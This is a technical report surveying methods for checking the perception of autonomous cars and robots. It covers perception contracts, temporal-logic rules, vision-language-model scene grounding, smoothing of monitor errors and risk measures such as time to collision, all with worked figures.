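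Near the centre of the lane, the share was very low because the group used the strict invariant, under which almost any error counts. When they required only that *V* stay below 1.27, the shares near the centre were no longer low. Low shares remained where the car was far from the centre and pointing away from it, where a mistake could take it off the road. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the shares as probabilities of safety, because they sampled positions and lighting evenly and these don't occur evenly in real driving.

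A ball also excludes many harmless errors. Astorga and colleagues instead learn the contract as a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests on the true and estimated values. A learning program builds a tree that accepts every acceptable estimate in the training data. A solver then searches for a pair of true and estimated values that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds the pair to its list of unacceptable examples and builds a new tree.

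People can read the results with some effort. One tree covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of centre and heading back towards it. If the distance and heading errors add up to less than 0.163, the tree accepts the estimate as long as the heading error is below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). If they add up to 0.415 or more, it rejects the estimate. Between those limits, it applies a further test.

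The group also applied the method, with a different network, to a farm robot that drives between crop rows 0.76 metres apart. In the table, a region is "clean" if every training estimate in it was acceptable. The figures are for the relaxed invariant and for trees that use all four true and estimated values.

| | Lane keeping | Crop rows |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 24,144 | 7,733 |
| Clean regions with a contract | 30 of 30 | 14 of 14 |
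| Other regions with a contract | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| New simulated runs | 800 | 400 |
| New estimates judged correctly, clean regions | 99.89% | 100% |
| New estimates judged correctly, other regions | 88.57% | 99.49% |

The lane-keeping contracts in the table are for speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. A constant 2.8 m/s should be easier. The paper claims contracts for all 30 clean regions at that speed, but its tables show only 26. The learning program probably isn't very dependable yet.

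The 88.57% is less worrying than it looks because the solver has checked that the contract accepts only harmless estimates, so most of the wrong judgements should be false alarms. The group acknowledges that this check falls short of a proof. The solver approximates some functions and sometimes reports counterexamples that aren't real, and the group accepted the contract when the solver found no genuine ones.

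None of this makes the two robots safe. When the car is at the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. Since the controller is provably safe with perfect perception, these failures can be attributed to LaneNet, with stronger evidence than a single rerun could give. The perception team now knows in which situations the network has to improve.

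A contract can also reveal errors that cause no harm in a particular run. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. This mistake breaks the invariant only at higher speeds, so a monitor that watches only the car would report nothing at low speed. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed.

All these results come from simulation, and each contract applies to one image at a time. The controllers also need only two numbers from perception, whereas a city car needs a list of perhaps dozens of moving objects. It is unclear how well the method would scale to that.

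### From a table of mistakes to the chance of breaking a rule

Developers already summarize the errors of a detector that outputs classes in a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the detector gave each possible answer. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray of Caltech use this table to calculate how likely a car is to obey a rule. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter adapted from their 2021 and 2023 papers, explains the method with a car approaching a crosswalk. If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk. If not, it must not stop in that cell. In either case, it must not stop earlier.

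The calculation goes like this:

1. Fix the truth, for example "there is a pedestrian at the crosswalk".
2. Divide each count in the pedestrian column by the column's total. This gives the probability of each answer from the detector.
3. For each position and speed of the car, work out what the controller would do after each answer.
4. Add the probabilities of all the answers that lead to the same next position and speed.

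The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. Existing software can calculate the probability that a run through the chain satisfies a temporal-logic formula. Researchers have since added confidence intervals and applied the approach to a network that guides taxiing aircraft.

The Caltech group tested PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives. The detector correctly identified 14,884 of 23,500 labelled pedestrians, or 63%, and only 64% of those within ten metres. The resulting probabilities of obeying the rule were far too low to meet the failure rates of one in a million or less that people often expect of such systems. The group expects better results from detectors that combine several sensors.

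Counting every pedestrian separately can also be too strict. A car approaching five people at a crosswalk has to stop whether the detector finds all five or only three. The researchers therefore made a second matrix, whose labels are statements such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band". But a detector gets credit under that label for finding someone behind the car even if it misses the person in front. So they also divided each band into segments about 2.5 metres wide, about the width of a car. When only pedestrians were present within ten metres, the detector gave the right label 72% of the time for whole bands and 65% for segments. The score therefore depends on how the tester groups the detector's answers, and the segments match the planner's needs best.

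The group claims that raising pedestrian recall doesn't always make the system safer. A detector can find more pedestrians by reporting one even when the evidence is weak, but then more of its reports are wrong. Under the group's formula, a detector with 90% recall and 90% precision (the share of reported pedestrians who are real) mistakes an obstacle for a pedestrian 5% of the time. At 99% recall and 60% precision, the figure is 33%, and the car stops for many obstacles it should have driven past.

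This result depends heavily on the rule, which counts a needless stop as a violation just like a failure to stop for a pedestrian. Needless stops can cause rear-end collisions, so a good rule should account for them, but most people would accept several needless stops to avoid hitting one pedestrian. The calculation shows that a team needs to know the rule and the controller to choose the best recall, not that high recall is dangerous.

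The method also works in reverse, deriving a minimum detection rate from a required probability of obeying the rule. In one example, the car must obey the pedestrian rule with probability 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. The detector must then recognise pedestrians at a rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never below 0.6. That is about 96% at one unit and 71% at five. A perception team could work with such numbers, but the requirement in this example is very weak. At five units, the car has to obey the rule only about half the time, and at ten units the required probability is zero.

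### Misses that last

The Markov chain draws a new answer from the confusion matrix at every step, regardless of the detector's earlier mistakes. But real mistakes often persist. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit street is about as hard to detect in the next frame as in this one.

In the street scene from the start of the report, the car had about 4 metres to spare. At 50 km/h it covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, or three frames, so it can tolerate one missed frame but not five in a row.

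Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames overall. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing five frames in a row is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.00001. If it always misses the next four frames after missing the first, the probability is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher. The table includes two cases in between, and the overall miss rate is 10% in every row.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Five misses in five frames | At least one miss in five frames |
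|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.066 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.10 |

All four detectors have the same confusion matrix. Assuming that misses are independent from frame to frame greatly underestimates how often long gaps occur, but overestimates how many runs have at least one miss. The assumption therefore makes the car look worse than it is if one missed frame is enough to spoil the approach to a crosswalk, but much better than it is if the car remembers objects for a few frames and only a long gap is dangerous.

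The Caltech group's model has no tracking, and they point out that a tracker would carry the car through a single missed frame. That is a fair reason to expect better results from a system with a tracker, but a tracker helps little against a miss that lasts two seconds. Testers could measure how long misses last as well as count them, since nuScenes has 20-second scenes labeled twice a second. I would trust a calculated probability of safety much more if it came with those measurements.

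### Rules about the detector's own output

Another way to catch lasting or erratic mistakes is to write rules about the sequence of detections itself. Researchers developed *Timed Quality Temporal Logic* (TQTL) for this in 2018. It extends the temporal logic of the last section with variables for objects and frame numbers. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give this example of such a rule:

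G( *x*. ∀*id*@*x*: (C(*x*, *id*) = cyclist ∧ P(*x*, *id*) > 0.7) → G( *y*. (*x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 5) → (C(*y*, *id*) = cyclist ∧ P(*y*, *id*) > 0.6) ) )

C is the class that the detector gives an object, and P is the detector's confidence in that class. The "*x*." stores the current frame number for later reference, and "∀*id*@*x*" means "for every object in frame *x*". If the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must keep reporting the same object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. The detector breaks the rule if it loses the cyclist or relabels the cyclist as a pedestrian during those frames. With "pedestrian" in place of "cyclist", the formula covers people on foot.

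When the group checked recorded drives from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector called SqueezeDet lost a cyclist in frames 84 and 85. They also suggest a looser rule, which accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. This may be good enough for a planner that only has to avoid hitting anyone, but it may not be for one that predicts where the person will go next, because cyclists move faster than pedestrians.

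TQTL can't describe how objects overlap or hide one another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds this ability with Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which treats bounding boxes as regions that a formula can intersect and compare. STPL can express the requirement that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point, or that an object not jump across the image between frames. Checking these formulas takes a lot of computation, so the paper's software works on recordings and limits how formulas may use time variables.

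These rules don't need true labels, so a team can run them on any recording. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used them to find inconsistencies in the human labels of public datasets.

But the rules test consistency, and a detector can be consistently wrong. It passes vacuously if it never reports a pedestrian, and it also passes if it calls a pedestrian a lamp post in every frame. A correct detector can also fail, for example when a cyclist gets off and walks, or when someone steps behind a van. Like the rules with symbolic entities, these rules depend on reliable tracking.

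The numbers in the formula are also somewhat arbitrary, since the five frames and the confidence of 0.6 weren't derived from braking distances. Engineers could choose better numbers by working backwards from the vehicle's braking distance. In the street scene, three missed frames used up the car's spare distance, so the formula should allow gaps of at most three frames, and fewer at higher speeds.

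### What a person could still recognise

Contracts and consistency rules don't specify how bad conditions can get before a failure is excusable. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses people as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

Checking this requires a measure of how much an image has changed for a human viewer. The measure used, Δᵥ, is zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is one minus a standard score of visual quality. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in images altered by one of eight types of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. Their answers gave a limit for each type, up to which people could still recognise the cars.

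The group used these limits to write two kinds of requirement. *Correctness-preservation* requires the network to be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation* requires it to keep giving the same answers, right or wrong. For frost, the limits are Δᵥ ≤ 0.84 for correctness and Δᵥ ≤ 0.91 for predictions.

This improves on the usual robustness tests, whose limit β has no particular justification. The group tested 13 image classifiers and reports that its method exposed weaknesses that existing methods missed. In the group's examples, the widely used classifier ResNet50 fails on several changed images in which people easily recognise a car.

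The correctness requirement is relative, though, so a network that recognises only 70% of cars in clear images satisfies it by recognising 70% in frosty ones. It is also an average over images, so, like the usual scores, it doesn't account for which mistakes are dangerous. And people are a questionable standard at night, when they see poorly and a robot with lidar may do much better. The limits are more useful for choosing test conditions. For example, a team with a perception contract could require its network to meet the contract in any frost up to 0.84, instead of only in the clear daylight and dawn scenes that Astorga and colleagues used for the lane-keeping car.

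## How does the checker know what is in the scene?

A formula can state exactly what counts as running a stop sign, but a program can't apply it without determining whether there is a stop sign. *Grounding* means deciding from data whether an atomic proposition, such as "a stop sign controls the ego's lane", is true at a given moment. The SGSM monitors took these truth values from the CARLA simulator's own records. Recordings of real streets don't come with such records, and if the grounding is wrong, a correct formula can give the wrong verdict.

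Woodlief writes in the 2025 dissertation *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* that the scene descriptions available today are either inaccurate or incomplete. A graph is inaccurate if, for example, it places a cyclist at 45 metres instead of 35, and incomplete if it omits traffic lights. The tester quickly notices that traffic lights are missing, because they can't write a rule about red lights. Inaccuracy is harder to notice, since the monitor still reports an ordinary pass or failure.

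### Five sources of truth

| Source | Cost | Typical errors | Independence from the robot's perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Almost nothing per frame | Debatable definitions; objects that no sensor could see | Complete, but only in simulation |
| Human labels | High, and rises with every frame | Slips and borderline cases | High, although people often see the same images |
| Maps and extra sensors | High at first, then low | Outdated maps; wrongly matched objects | Depends on whether the robot uses them too |
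| A second learned model that builds the graph | Low once trained | Missed objects, broken tracks | Low if it shares sensors and training data |
| A vision-language model that answers questions | Often seconds per image | Wrong distances, a habit of answering "yes" | Unclear |

Simulator state is the obvious choice when there is a simulator, because the robot's network can't affect it. The checker's result still depends on how someone defined terms such as "road". When LAV drove onto a median in the SGSM study, the monitor recorded that the car had left the road, because the median didn't belong to any lane. A tester who counts the median as part of the road would disagree.

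People can label recordings of real streets, using later frames to identify a dark shape in an earlier one. But labelling takes a lot of work, because five minutes of driving at two frames a second produces 600 images, each with perhaps a dozen objects. Labellers also make mistakes, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues found in public datasets.

Extra sensors and maps can help a great deal. For *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, a group at McMaster University built scene graphs for 850 recordings of 15 seconds each and searched them for scenarios such as a car cutting in from the right. The first graphs used only the front camera. RoadScene2Vec, an open-source generator, placed the detected objects by fixed rules, one of which assumed that every road has three lanes with the ego vehicle in the middle one. The group then added positions and speeds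 from the dataset's annotations, and after that a detailed map. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

| Information in the graph | Cut-in from the right | Following a car within 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Plus annotated positions and speeds | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Plus map | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The camera-only graphs were close to useless for detecting car-following, because they showed it in 99% of the recordings that contained it and in about 91% of those that didn't. With the map added, many of the remaining errors came from tracking. The score rises from 0.61 to 0.80 if it ignores which vehicle the program picked out.

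However, the gains in the table are partly circular. The group had no independent labels for these two scenarios, so it made a benchmark by applying rules to the same annotations and maps it had added to the graphs. The graphs with these additions were therefore bound to agree more with the benchmark. A person checked 30 of the benchmark's scenarios, which can expose wrong entries but not missing ones. The poor camera-only scores are more informative because those graphs didn't use the benchmark's sources.

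### Training a model to build the graph

To get better graphs from a single camera, Toledo tried *vision-language models*, networks that take an image and a written question and reply in text. He first needed images with known answers, so he created DriST (Driving Scenes with Triplets), a dataset of 209,590 images from the public driving datasets nuScenes, Waymo and KITTI. Each answer is a triplet, such as ⟨vehicle, within 25 m, ego⟩.

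A triplet describes each object by its type (vehicle, person or bicycle), direction (left, in front or right) and distance (up to 25 metres, 25 to 40, or 40 to 60). Toledo chose the distance bands to match safe braking distances at 25, 35 and 45 mph. A program computed the triplets from the datasets' three-dimensional boxes after removing objects hidden behind others.

He then compared four ways of questioning a model:

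- One request for every triplet in the image.
- A yes-or-no question for each type of object and each relation, 18 in all, with a count if the answer is yes.
- A red box around one object at a time, with a request for its triplets.
- The same red box, with six yes-or-no questions about the object.

The table gives F1 scores for two of the models. Toledo tested LLaVA 1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, both as released and after further training on DriST.

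| Way of asking | LLaVA 1.5 as released | LLaVA 1.5 trained on DriST | GPT-4 Turbo | Seconds per image (trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| 18 questions | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| Box, one request | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 4.3 |
| Box, six questions | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 5.4 |

Training on driving scenes helped. RoadScene2Vec scored only 0.27 on the same images. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are a poor guide to current general-purpose models because it is now several generations old and Toledo tested it on just 90 images instead of 900 to save money.

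LLaVA 1.5 as released answered "yes" to every question about a boxed object, as did two other models, so its 0.56 in the bottom row doesn't show understanding. Two of the six relations are true of each object, so a model that always answers "yes" finds every true triplet, but only a third of its answers are correct. This gives an F1 of 0.50, which is LLaVA's score on KITTI. Its average is higher, probably because the other two datasets include images with no objects, which count as perfect. GPT-4 Turbo scored only slightly better, at 0.61.

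The 0.93 was scored with red boxes taken from the datasets' annotations, so the model never had to find the objects itself. Toledo accepts that scores with boxes are an upper bound. Without boxes, the trained model did worst on nuScenes, where some images are dark or blurred, and with boxes the gap between datasets almost disappeared. Toledo suggests that the boxes focus the model's attention. They also show it that an object is there, which is what a detector is most likely to miss in the dark. He breaks the scores down by model, way of asking and dataset but not by relation, so they don't show whether distances are harder than directions.

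### From triplets to verdicts

Toledo then used the best model, with boxes and six questions, to monitor three braking rules on 199 Waymo recordings that he hadn't used to train it. The simplest rule requires the car to brake if, for two frames, anything is within 25 metres and the car is going at least 25 mph. He compared the verdicts with those from the annotated triplets.

| Object's distance and car's speed | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | Correct passes at that speed | Correct passes below that speed |
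|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 m, 25 mph or more | 14 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 164 |
| 25–40 m, 35 mph or more | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 184 |
| 40–60 m, 45 mph or more | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 189 |

(The first row adds up to 200, so one of its counts must be off by one.)

The monitor found 27 of the 34 violations, or 79%. In one of the violations it missed, a car was just under 40 metres away, but the model put it in the next distance band.

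Toledo gives the false-alarm rate as about 1% for each of the first two rules. But most of the correct passes come from recordings in which the car never reached the speed at which the rule applies, so a mistake about an object couldn't cause a false alarm. In the 27 rule-and-recording pairs in which the car was fast enough and obeyed the rule, the monitor raised four false alarms, or 15%. The sample is small, but 15% is a fairer estimate of how the monitor would do on a motorway.

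The vocabulary also limits the rules. DriST has no lanes, lights or signs, so these graphs can't be used to check the stop-sign rule. "Anything within 25 metres" includes a car parked at the kerb, which may be why 19 of the 36 recordings at 25 mph or more break the first rule. The model is also too slow for a moving car. Toledo built another generator for that purpose around UniAD, a network that locates objects in three dimensions and marks out lanes.

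### Asking a general-purpose model

A vision-language model can also answer questions that no driving dataset has labels for. The McMaster group wanted to find school buses with their stop signs extended, so it asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about every frame of each recording that included a school bus. None of the 850 dataset recordings contained an extended sign, so the group added seven dashcam videos that did.

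The model recognised the extended sign in all seven videos that showed one, but it also reported one in seven recordings without one. Half of its reports were therefore false, even though it was correct about 99.2% of the recordings without an extended sign. This is hard to avoid when an event is rare, and the events that matter most to safety testers usually are. The model did better with common conditions, scoring 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for the road surface against human labels.

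Asking the same question several times can catch bad answers. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), a mobile robot with an arm checks facts such as "the cup is on the table" before and after each action. It puts several paraphrases of the question to a vision-language model and takes the majority answer. If the answers differ, or if the model reports that the view is insufficient, the robot moves to a viewpoint that the model suggests and asks again. After a fixed number of moves, it accepts the latest majority answer even if the answers still conflict.

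The robot completed 88% of 100 real-world tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. These rates don't measure the accuracy of the answers. The new viewpoint is probably more valuable than the paraphrases, because asking about the same image in five different wordings adds no information about the cup. A model that mistakes a shadow for a cup may do so in all five.

In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) give some reasons to doubt that testers can use the model's confidence as a warning instead. They paired a camera-equipped four-legged robot with a small robot car that had no camera, and used a vision-language model to describe the scene for both. The model was most confident about people (0.87 on average, at 0.9 metres) and least confident about cabinets (0.61, at 1.0 metres). A safety margin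 that shrank as confidence rose would leave the least room around people.

The study also compared confidence with a risk score for each decision cycle. The correlation was only 0.30, so confidence accounts for about 9% of the variation in risk. Distance to the nearest obstacle had a correlation of −0.61 and accounts for 37%. Confidence was higher when risk was higher, probably because the people in the tests stood close to the robot. These data don't establish how well confidence predicts position errors, because the risk score doesn't measure how far the model misplaced an object. There is still good reason to treat confidence and position error separately, since a model can correctly recognise a person but misjudge where the person's feet touch the floor, especially from a low camera.

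### Propositions without words

All the methods so far need a name for each fact, such as "holding" or "near", and some way to recognise it. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replace the names with example images. A pretrained network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar scenes have similar lists. The tester supplies pictures of, say, an object that the gripper hasn't grasped. The proposition is true when the current embedding *z* is close enough to at least one of the pictures' embeddings *g*:

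min over *g* of ‖*z* − *g*‖ ≤ ε

The usual operators, such as "always" and "until", then combine these propositions. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the rule is that the object must always be ungrasped. The distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the first three are within the limit, so the rule fails at the fourth frame, in which the gripper has closed on the object.

The result depends on ε, and the paper gives two ways to choose it. One picks the value with the best F1 on labelled runs. The other, *conformal prediction*, aims to limit missed detections. For each labelled run, it takes the largest distance at which the proposition was actually true. It then sets ε to one of the larger of these distances. With 99 runs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, it picks the 90th smallest. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones, but testers searching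 for unusual dangers deliberately look for runs that differ from them.

In a simulated navigation task, the second method raised recall for "the robot has reached the goal" from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as the safety-oriented choice. A loose limit is safer for a forbidden region because it gives more warnings, but for a goal that the robot must reach, it makes it easier to pass a robot that never got there. The tester therefore has to decide separately for each proposition whether a loose or a strict limit is safer.

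On five recordings of real robot arms, the method recognised the phases of a task with a mean F1 of 0.81, and it got their order right in four of the recordings. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, scored 0.39. The result is promising, but five recordings are very few, and the comparison used a small version of a 2024 model.

Comparing embeddings lets a tester add a new concept with a few pictures instead of a new detector. But nobody can judge an embedding distance of 0.409 the way they can judge SGSM's seven-metre threshold, because the distance has no unit and would mean something else with another network. It is also unclear why a scene is far from the example. The gripper may have closed, or someone may have moved a lamp. The paper acknowledges that people can't yet fully interpret these propositions, and that the method fails when the network gives similar embeddings to different situations.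 The method also still relies on words, since someone has to label frames as "grasped" or "not grasped" to set ε.

### One wrong frame in a hundred

An error rate that sounds low for one image can ruin the verdict on a whole drive. Suppose a rule must always hold, the robot obeys it, and the checker wrongly reports a violation in 1% of frames. Five minutes at two frames a second is 600 frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

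1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

To bring this down to 1%, the checker could make only about one false report in 60,000 frames.

For a rule that something must eventually happen, the same error produces a false pass. If the rule is "the robot eventually picks up the part" and the checker wrongly reports a pick-up in 1% of frames, a robot that never touches the part has a 99.8% chance of passing. The stop-sign rule has a smaller version of this problem. If a car takes five seconds (ten frames) to reach the sign and never stops, there is an almost 10% chance that the checker wrongly reports "ego is stopped" in at least one frame and counts the required stop as made.

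A common remedy is *smoothing*, in which the checker raises an alarm only after several bad frames in a row. The table shows how well this works over 600 frames with a 1% error rate. In the last column, half of all false reports are followed by another in the next frame.

| Bad frames in a row needed for an alarm | False-alarm chance, independent errors | False-alarm chance, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
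| 1 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 53% |

Smoothing is very effective against independent errors but much less effective against persistent ones. False reports can persist, just as a detector's misses can, so testers need to know how long false reports last before choosing how many frames to smooth over.

Smoothing also hides real violations. At two frames a second, a three-frame filter can't detect anything that lasts less than a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. The filter can miss longer violations too. If the checker has a 90% chance of recognising a real violation in each frame, independently of the others, it will almost certainly catch a three-frame violation at least once, but the filter requires it to be right in all three frames, and the chance of that is only 73%. A higher frame rate reduces the delay, but neighbouring frames then look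 more alike, so an error in one is more likely to recur in the next.

### Shared blind spots

A more serious objection to learned grounding is that if the checker misses the same pedestrian as the robot, the test passes even though the robot drives too close.

Suppose the robot and the checker each overlook a pedestrian in 1% of runs, and the robot breaks a distance rule every time it does so. In 10,000 runs, there are 100 violations. If the two make their mistakes independently, the tester finds about 99 of them. If they overlook the same pedestrians, the tester finds none, even though the checker is 99% accurate. The tester needs to know the checker's accuracy in the runs where the robot failed. The scores above don't measure this, because they compare a checker with annotations on ordinary images.

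Some overlap is likely because the checker often uses the robot's own camera images, and both networks may have learned from the same public datasets. In Embedding Temporal Logic, the overlap can be total if the robot's controller and the monitor use the same embedding network, because neither can distinguish two scenes that have the same embedding.

Even a mathematical safety check can inherit errors from the model that describes the scene. Dwedar and colleagues use such a check on two robots. Before a robot moves, the check calculates every position it could reach in the next 1.5 seconds and blocks the command if any of them overlaps an obstacle. But the obstacles come from a vision-language model's description, so if the model misses a chair, the check can approve a path through it. A second condition reduces this risk by requiring the robot to stay on floor that the model has marked as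 passable. At the top of a staircase, the obstacle check found no problem in any of 361 decision cycles, and only the floor condition stopped the robot. Requiring evidence of safe ground as well as an absence of obstacles therefore helps, although the model can also mark the wrong area as floor.

The strongest reply to the objection is to have the checker take the pedestrian's position from the simulator, which records it regardless of what either network reports. This removes the shared blind spot for any run that a tester can simulate. It doesn't work for recordings of real streets, and simulated images may not cause the same errors in the robot's perception as real ones.

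On a real street, the next best option is a different kind of sensor. Lidar supplies its own light, so a lidar-based checker may easily detect a pedestrian in dark clothes who is nearly invisible to a camera. The benefit is smaller if the robot already uses lidar, and neither cameras nor lidar can see through a van. Lidar also can't detect whether a traffic light is red, so using it works better for checking rules about distance than rules about signals.

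Some testers would instead run a slower, larger model after the drive. At 5.4 seconds per image, Toledo's trained model would need about 54 minutes for a five-minute drive, which is acceptable offline. But a larger model given the same single image can miss the same objects the robot missed. Using the whole recording helps an offline checker more than using a larger model. The checker can identify a pedestrian clearly at ten metres and trace the track back to 40 metres, where the pedestrian was only a few dark pixels in the robot's image. This only works if the pedestrian becomes visible at some point.

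Human audits can catch errors that all the machines share, but only if people review runs that passed, because reviewing alarms alone reveals false alarms and never missed violations. Random samples are weak when violations are rare. If auditors find no mistakes in 300 passed runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the passes are wrong. They can use their time better by focusing on runs where two sources disagree, such as when lidar detected something solid in the lane and the camera-based checker detected nothing. Some of the sample should still be random, because selecting by disagreement leaves out every run in which all the sources made the same mistake.

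## What makes a scenario high-risk?

Most driving is uneventful, so nearly all randomly chosen test runs will cover situations that any working system can handle. Testers therefore look for *high-risk scenarios*, in which harm is comparatively likely, severe, or both, given how often the scenario occurs. To find them, testers need a definition of risk and a measure of it that a program can calculate for each run.

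### Risk as expected harm

Safety engineers often define *risk* as expected harm:

risk = exposure × probability of harm × severity

Exposure is how often the robot meets the scenario, the probability of harm is the chance that an encounter ends badly, and severity is how bad the result is. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, estimate a car's total risk by multiplying these three quantities for each scenario and adding up the results across the car's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive.

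BMW used a more detailed version for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give this formula for brief events, such as another car cutting in:

injury rate = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λₛ is how many times per hour the event happens, p_b is the probability that the system reacts dangerously, p_c is the probability that this reaction leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision injures someone. BMW accounts for severity by calculating separate rates for light, severe and fatal injuries.

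Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when one condition affects several factors. Suppose half of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen at night. By day, the network misses 1% of pedestrians, and 10% of those misses cause a collision. At night, it misses 9%, and 50% of those misses cause a collision. The averages are 5% and 30%, which multiply to 1.5%, but the true collision rate is 2.3% because misses are more common at night, when they are also more likely to cause a collision. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting such a scenario into sub-scenarios or using cautious estimates.

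Exposure also depends on the robot. An automated car that leaves long gaps will probably have more drivers cut in front of it than a human driver would. For this reason, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) and the literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) object to estimating exposure from human driving.

### Hardest, likeliest and most harmful

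The scenario in which the network fails most often may be very rare. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) contrasts failing to detect a car ahead, which deserves priority because that situation is common, with failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing. The table adds two more scenarios and invented figures. Rates are per million hours of driving, and the highest value in each of four columns is in bold.

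| Scenario | Encounters | Chance of a miss | Misses | Collisions per miss | Serious injuries per collision | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on a zebra crossing | 0.001 | **90%** | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.00009 |
| Car braking in a slow queue | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | **1,000** | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Coach lying across a motorway | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.5 | **10** | 0.05 |
| Pedestrian on an unlit road | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | **2** |

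The pedestrian scenario has by far the highest risk, although the zebra is the hardest object for the network, the queue scenario is the most likely to produce a failure, and a failure in the coach scenario would do the most harm. To cut the pedestrian scenario's risk to 0.1 serious injuries per million hours, a team would have to reduce the miss rate on unlit roads from 2% to 0.1%.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals for a search program: *falsification*, which means finding any run that violates a property, finding the most probable violation, and estimating the total probability of a violation. None of these accounts for severity unless it is written into the property. If the property is "no collisions", the queue contributes 100 violations per million hours and the pedestrian scenario four, although the pedestrian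 scenario causes 20 times as many serious injuries. A tester can correct this by writing a separate property for each level of harm, such as "no collision with a person above 10 km/h".

### Time to collision

None of these products can guide a search from one run to the next, because nearly every run ends without harm. The search needs a measure of how close each run came to harm. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the street scene from the start of the report, the car is 18 metres from the pedestrian at 50 km/h, so the TTC is 1.3 seconds.

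TTC is useful because it can rank runs even when all of them ended safely. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) simulated 10,000 encounters in which a car approached a slower vehicle, and none ended in a collision. The study could still identify the most critical runs by their lowest TTC and concentrate further simulations around them.

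The same TTC can describe very different levels of danger, however. At 50 km/h, a TTC of 1.3 seconds leaves 18 metres, and a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14 to stop. At 100 km/h, the same TTC leaves 36 metres, but the car needs 55. A car five metres behind a lorry at the same speed has no finite TTC, since the gap isn't closing. A robot arm has to bring the TTC close to zero to hand someone a cup.

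Some researchers call a measure of this kind "risk". Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-HRPT*, train a network to predict the TTC of each road user from camera images, and calculate a "RiskValue" as follows:

R = p / (μ + 0.1), with p = 1 / (1 + σ²)

μ is the predicted TTC in seconds and σ² is the variance of the prediction. The formula has no term for severity or exposure, so it measures urgency. It also falls as the prediction becomes less certain. The system flags an area only if R is above 0.3 and p is above 0.7. A lone pedestrian with a predicted TTC of one second and a standard deviation of one second has an R of 0.45 but a p of only 0.5, so the system raises no alarm. That may prevent false alarms in a moving car, but a tester should want to look at exactly such cases.

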